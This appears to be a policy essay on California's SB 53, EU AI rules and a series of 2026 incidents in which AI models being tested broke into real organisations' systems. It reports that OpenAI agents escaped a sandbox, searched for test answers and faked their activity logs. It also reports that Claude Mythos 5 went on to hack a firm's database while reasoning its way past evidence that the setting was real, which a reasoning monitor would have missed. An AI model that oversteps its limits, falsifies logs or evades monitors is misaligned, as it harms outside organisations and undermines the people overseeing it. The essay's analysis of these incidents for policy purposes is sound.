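The state does not have to publish a count of incidents until 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, must begin releasing anonymised totals every year (McGuireWoods, 2025). The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025), but legislators and the governor can see them, possibly with parts removed. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according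 to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Developers' safety frameworks are public, which makes broken or weakened promises easier to notice. The Future of Life Institute's latest safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels. SB 53 is only partly responsible for this finding, because companies were already publishing such promises voluntarily before it passed. The law requires them to keep publishing, but it may also encourage vaguer promises, since the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework.

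Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law similar to California's and New York's. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But *Trust but Verify* still treats as open questions which companies such laws should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

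The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied for longer, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2026. Companies that follow the code of practice send their safety reports to the AI Office, and outsiders see much less. So in the first year, the public has received more documents than findings, both in Europe and in California. Supporters of process rules can fairly reply that a year is short, and that California's results reflect a compromise because the legislature softened its bill to overcome industry resistance. Even so, the claim that such rules would soon supply the missing evidence has weak support so far.

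### Break-ins that nobody had to report

In the summer of 2026 AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests, and California's reporting duty did not cover any of the cases. The first case came to light because the victim, Hugging Face, noticed it. The company, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced on 16 July that an intruder had breached its systems. On 21 July OpenAI said its models were responsible. It had been measuring their hacking ability with the usual safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models escaped and searched for the answers to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack and that agents faked parts of their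 activity logs.

Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, described three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. A wider search in August found a fourth case, from January. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 got into a security firm's database.

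Other disclosures followed. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

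A state emergency official told the August hearing that OpenAI's break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, which covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law also has a clause on models that deceive their developers, which might apply because the agents faked their logs. KQED reads the clause's exception for tests designed to provoke deception as covering this test, though one could argue that it doesn't, since the test was meant to measure hacking. Even without the exception, officials would have needed evidence of a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is hard to judge without knowing why the agents faked the logs.

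A lower threshold alone would not have revealed the January case, because SB 53's reporting deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, and Anthropic did not discover this one for about seven months. A duty to search test records regularly would have been more useful. Anthropic's final search covered about 481 million transcripts, and the first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. A smaller developer might struggle to pay for such a search, but it would also have fewer records.

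Because disclosure was voluntary, the companies decided what outsiders could examine. OpenAI let investigators from METR and Redwood Research see records from 18 days, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's response was adequate. Anthropic has since promised METR much wider access for an initial eight weeks, including to records from outside the period of the incidents.

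### What the incidents taught

In July Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to operational failure, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the model claimed to believe. Its researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points, with clearer evidence that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. It found no attempts to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned exercise.

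If a law had required a report of the cause within 15 days, the reported cause would have been wrong. Reporting duties need to allow later corrections, as the EU's code does.

The incidents also show that a low rate can be misleading. The first three cases involved six runs, found in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude could have reached the internet, or roughly one run in 23,500. But when researchers rebuilt the circumstances of the Mythos 5 case, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The behaviour had been rare mainly because those circumstances seldom arose. Two newer models showed the same willingness about 30 percent of the time, though they may have correctly guessed that the replica was a simulation.

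Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a security exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. A monitor of written reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was happening. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they occur would have caught it.

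Research on model internals contributed little to these findings. It gave weak evidence that some of what Mythos 5 wrote differed from its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state supported. Anthropic searched the training data and could not identify a single root cause. Most of the useful lessons came from rerunning the models and from reading old transcripts, which Anthropic could do only because it had kept them.

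People who favour waiting can point out that lawmakers know far more about models escaping control than they did in 2024, when members of Congress called such dangers hypothetical. But that knowledge came from learning by doing, and some of the harm fell on organisations whose systems the models entered and who had not agreed to the risk. Several of the models had not been released when the incidents happened, so a licence required only at release would have come too late. This weakens the usual assumption, which the economic models share, that release is the dangerous step.

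### How lawmakers responded

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the OpenAI break-in. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described this as reviving parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed.

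The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November, about four months after OpenAI's disclosure. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release, the state would:

- Set baseline safety standards that every AI company must follow.
- Require independent testing during training, development and deployment.
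- Widen the duty to report incidents.
- Gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- Gain the power to cap the use of AI to build its own successors.

The plan needs new legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work on it with the legislature from January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Members of Congress announced a revised FRONTIER Act and a new SAFE AI Act in the same week. Newsom had signed two narrower bills, which set up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors.

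SB 1047 already contained outside audits and a shutdown requirement, so after two years of waiting, California returned to some of the same ideas. The newer proposals reach further into development, and the summer's incidents gave legislators a concrete reason for that. Electoral politics was also an influence, since November was an election month and the press release attacks President Trump by name.

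Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident. That is uncertain, because the bill required reporting only if an incident also increased the risk of critical harm. The bill's audits might have done more. Even without knowledge of model internals, an auditor could plausibly have noticed that Anthropic's test environments were connected to the internet. An audit would have been less likely to prevent the OpenAI incident, because the models exploited a flaw that nobody knew about. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had urged a veto of SB 1047, said they did not regret it. Khanna would prefer federal regulation.

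### Effects on investment and releases

Opponents of early AI laws predicted less investment and later products, but the first laws give economists little with which to test this. The usual method compares the change in investment $I$ among firms that a law binds with the change among similar firms that it leaves free:

$$\text{effect} = \left(I^{\text{bound}}_{\text{after}} - I^{\text{bound}}_{\text{before}}\right) - \left(I^{\text{free}}_{\text{after}} - I^{\text{free}}_{\text{before}}\right).$$

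Subtracting the change among similar firms that a law doesn't cover removes the effect of booms and slumps that hit everyone. But SB 53's heaviest duties fall on a few very large developers, and few similar firms stay out of California. Colorado's original law never took effect, and the EU's high-risk duties haven't yet, so there is no period afterward to study. Economists could still measure what firms did in anticipation. But firms that expected a postponement would have changed little, so a small effect would not show that the duties weren't costly.

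The evidence on cost is indirect. The EU's statement that compliance was a heavier burden than expected draws partly on consultations with businesses, which know their costs but also gain from reporting high ones. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim and colleagues, after more than ten months under California's SB 53. The law's maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, is less than a millionth of that valuation. The law did not deter investors from backing one of the largest developers, but rapid growth in the industry could hide a sizeable effect, and a start-up might find the same duties much harder to afford.

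OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 also suggests that complying with the law was not very expensive for the company. But OpenAI had just had an embarrassing incident, and large firms can benefit from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

Better measurements may become possible from January 2027, when lenders and employers in Colorado are due to come under rules that those in neighbouring states do not face. The EU's high-risk duties should allow another comparison from December 2027, if the dates hold. Both comparisons will concern automated decisions about people, so they won't show much about the cost of licensing frontier models, which the EU and the American states have not yet tried.
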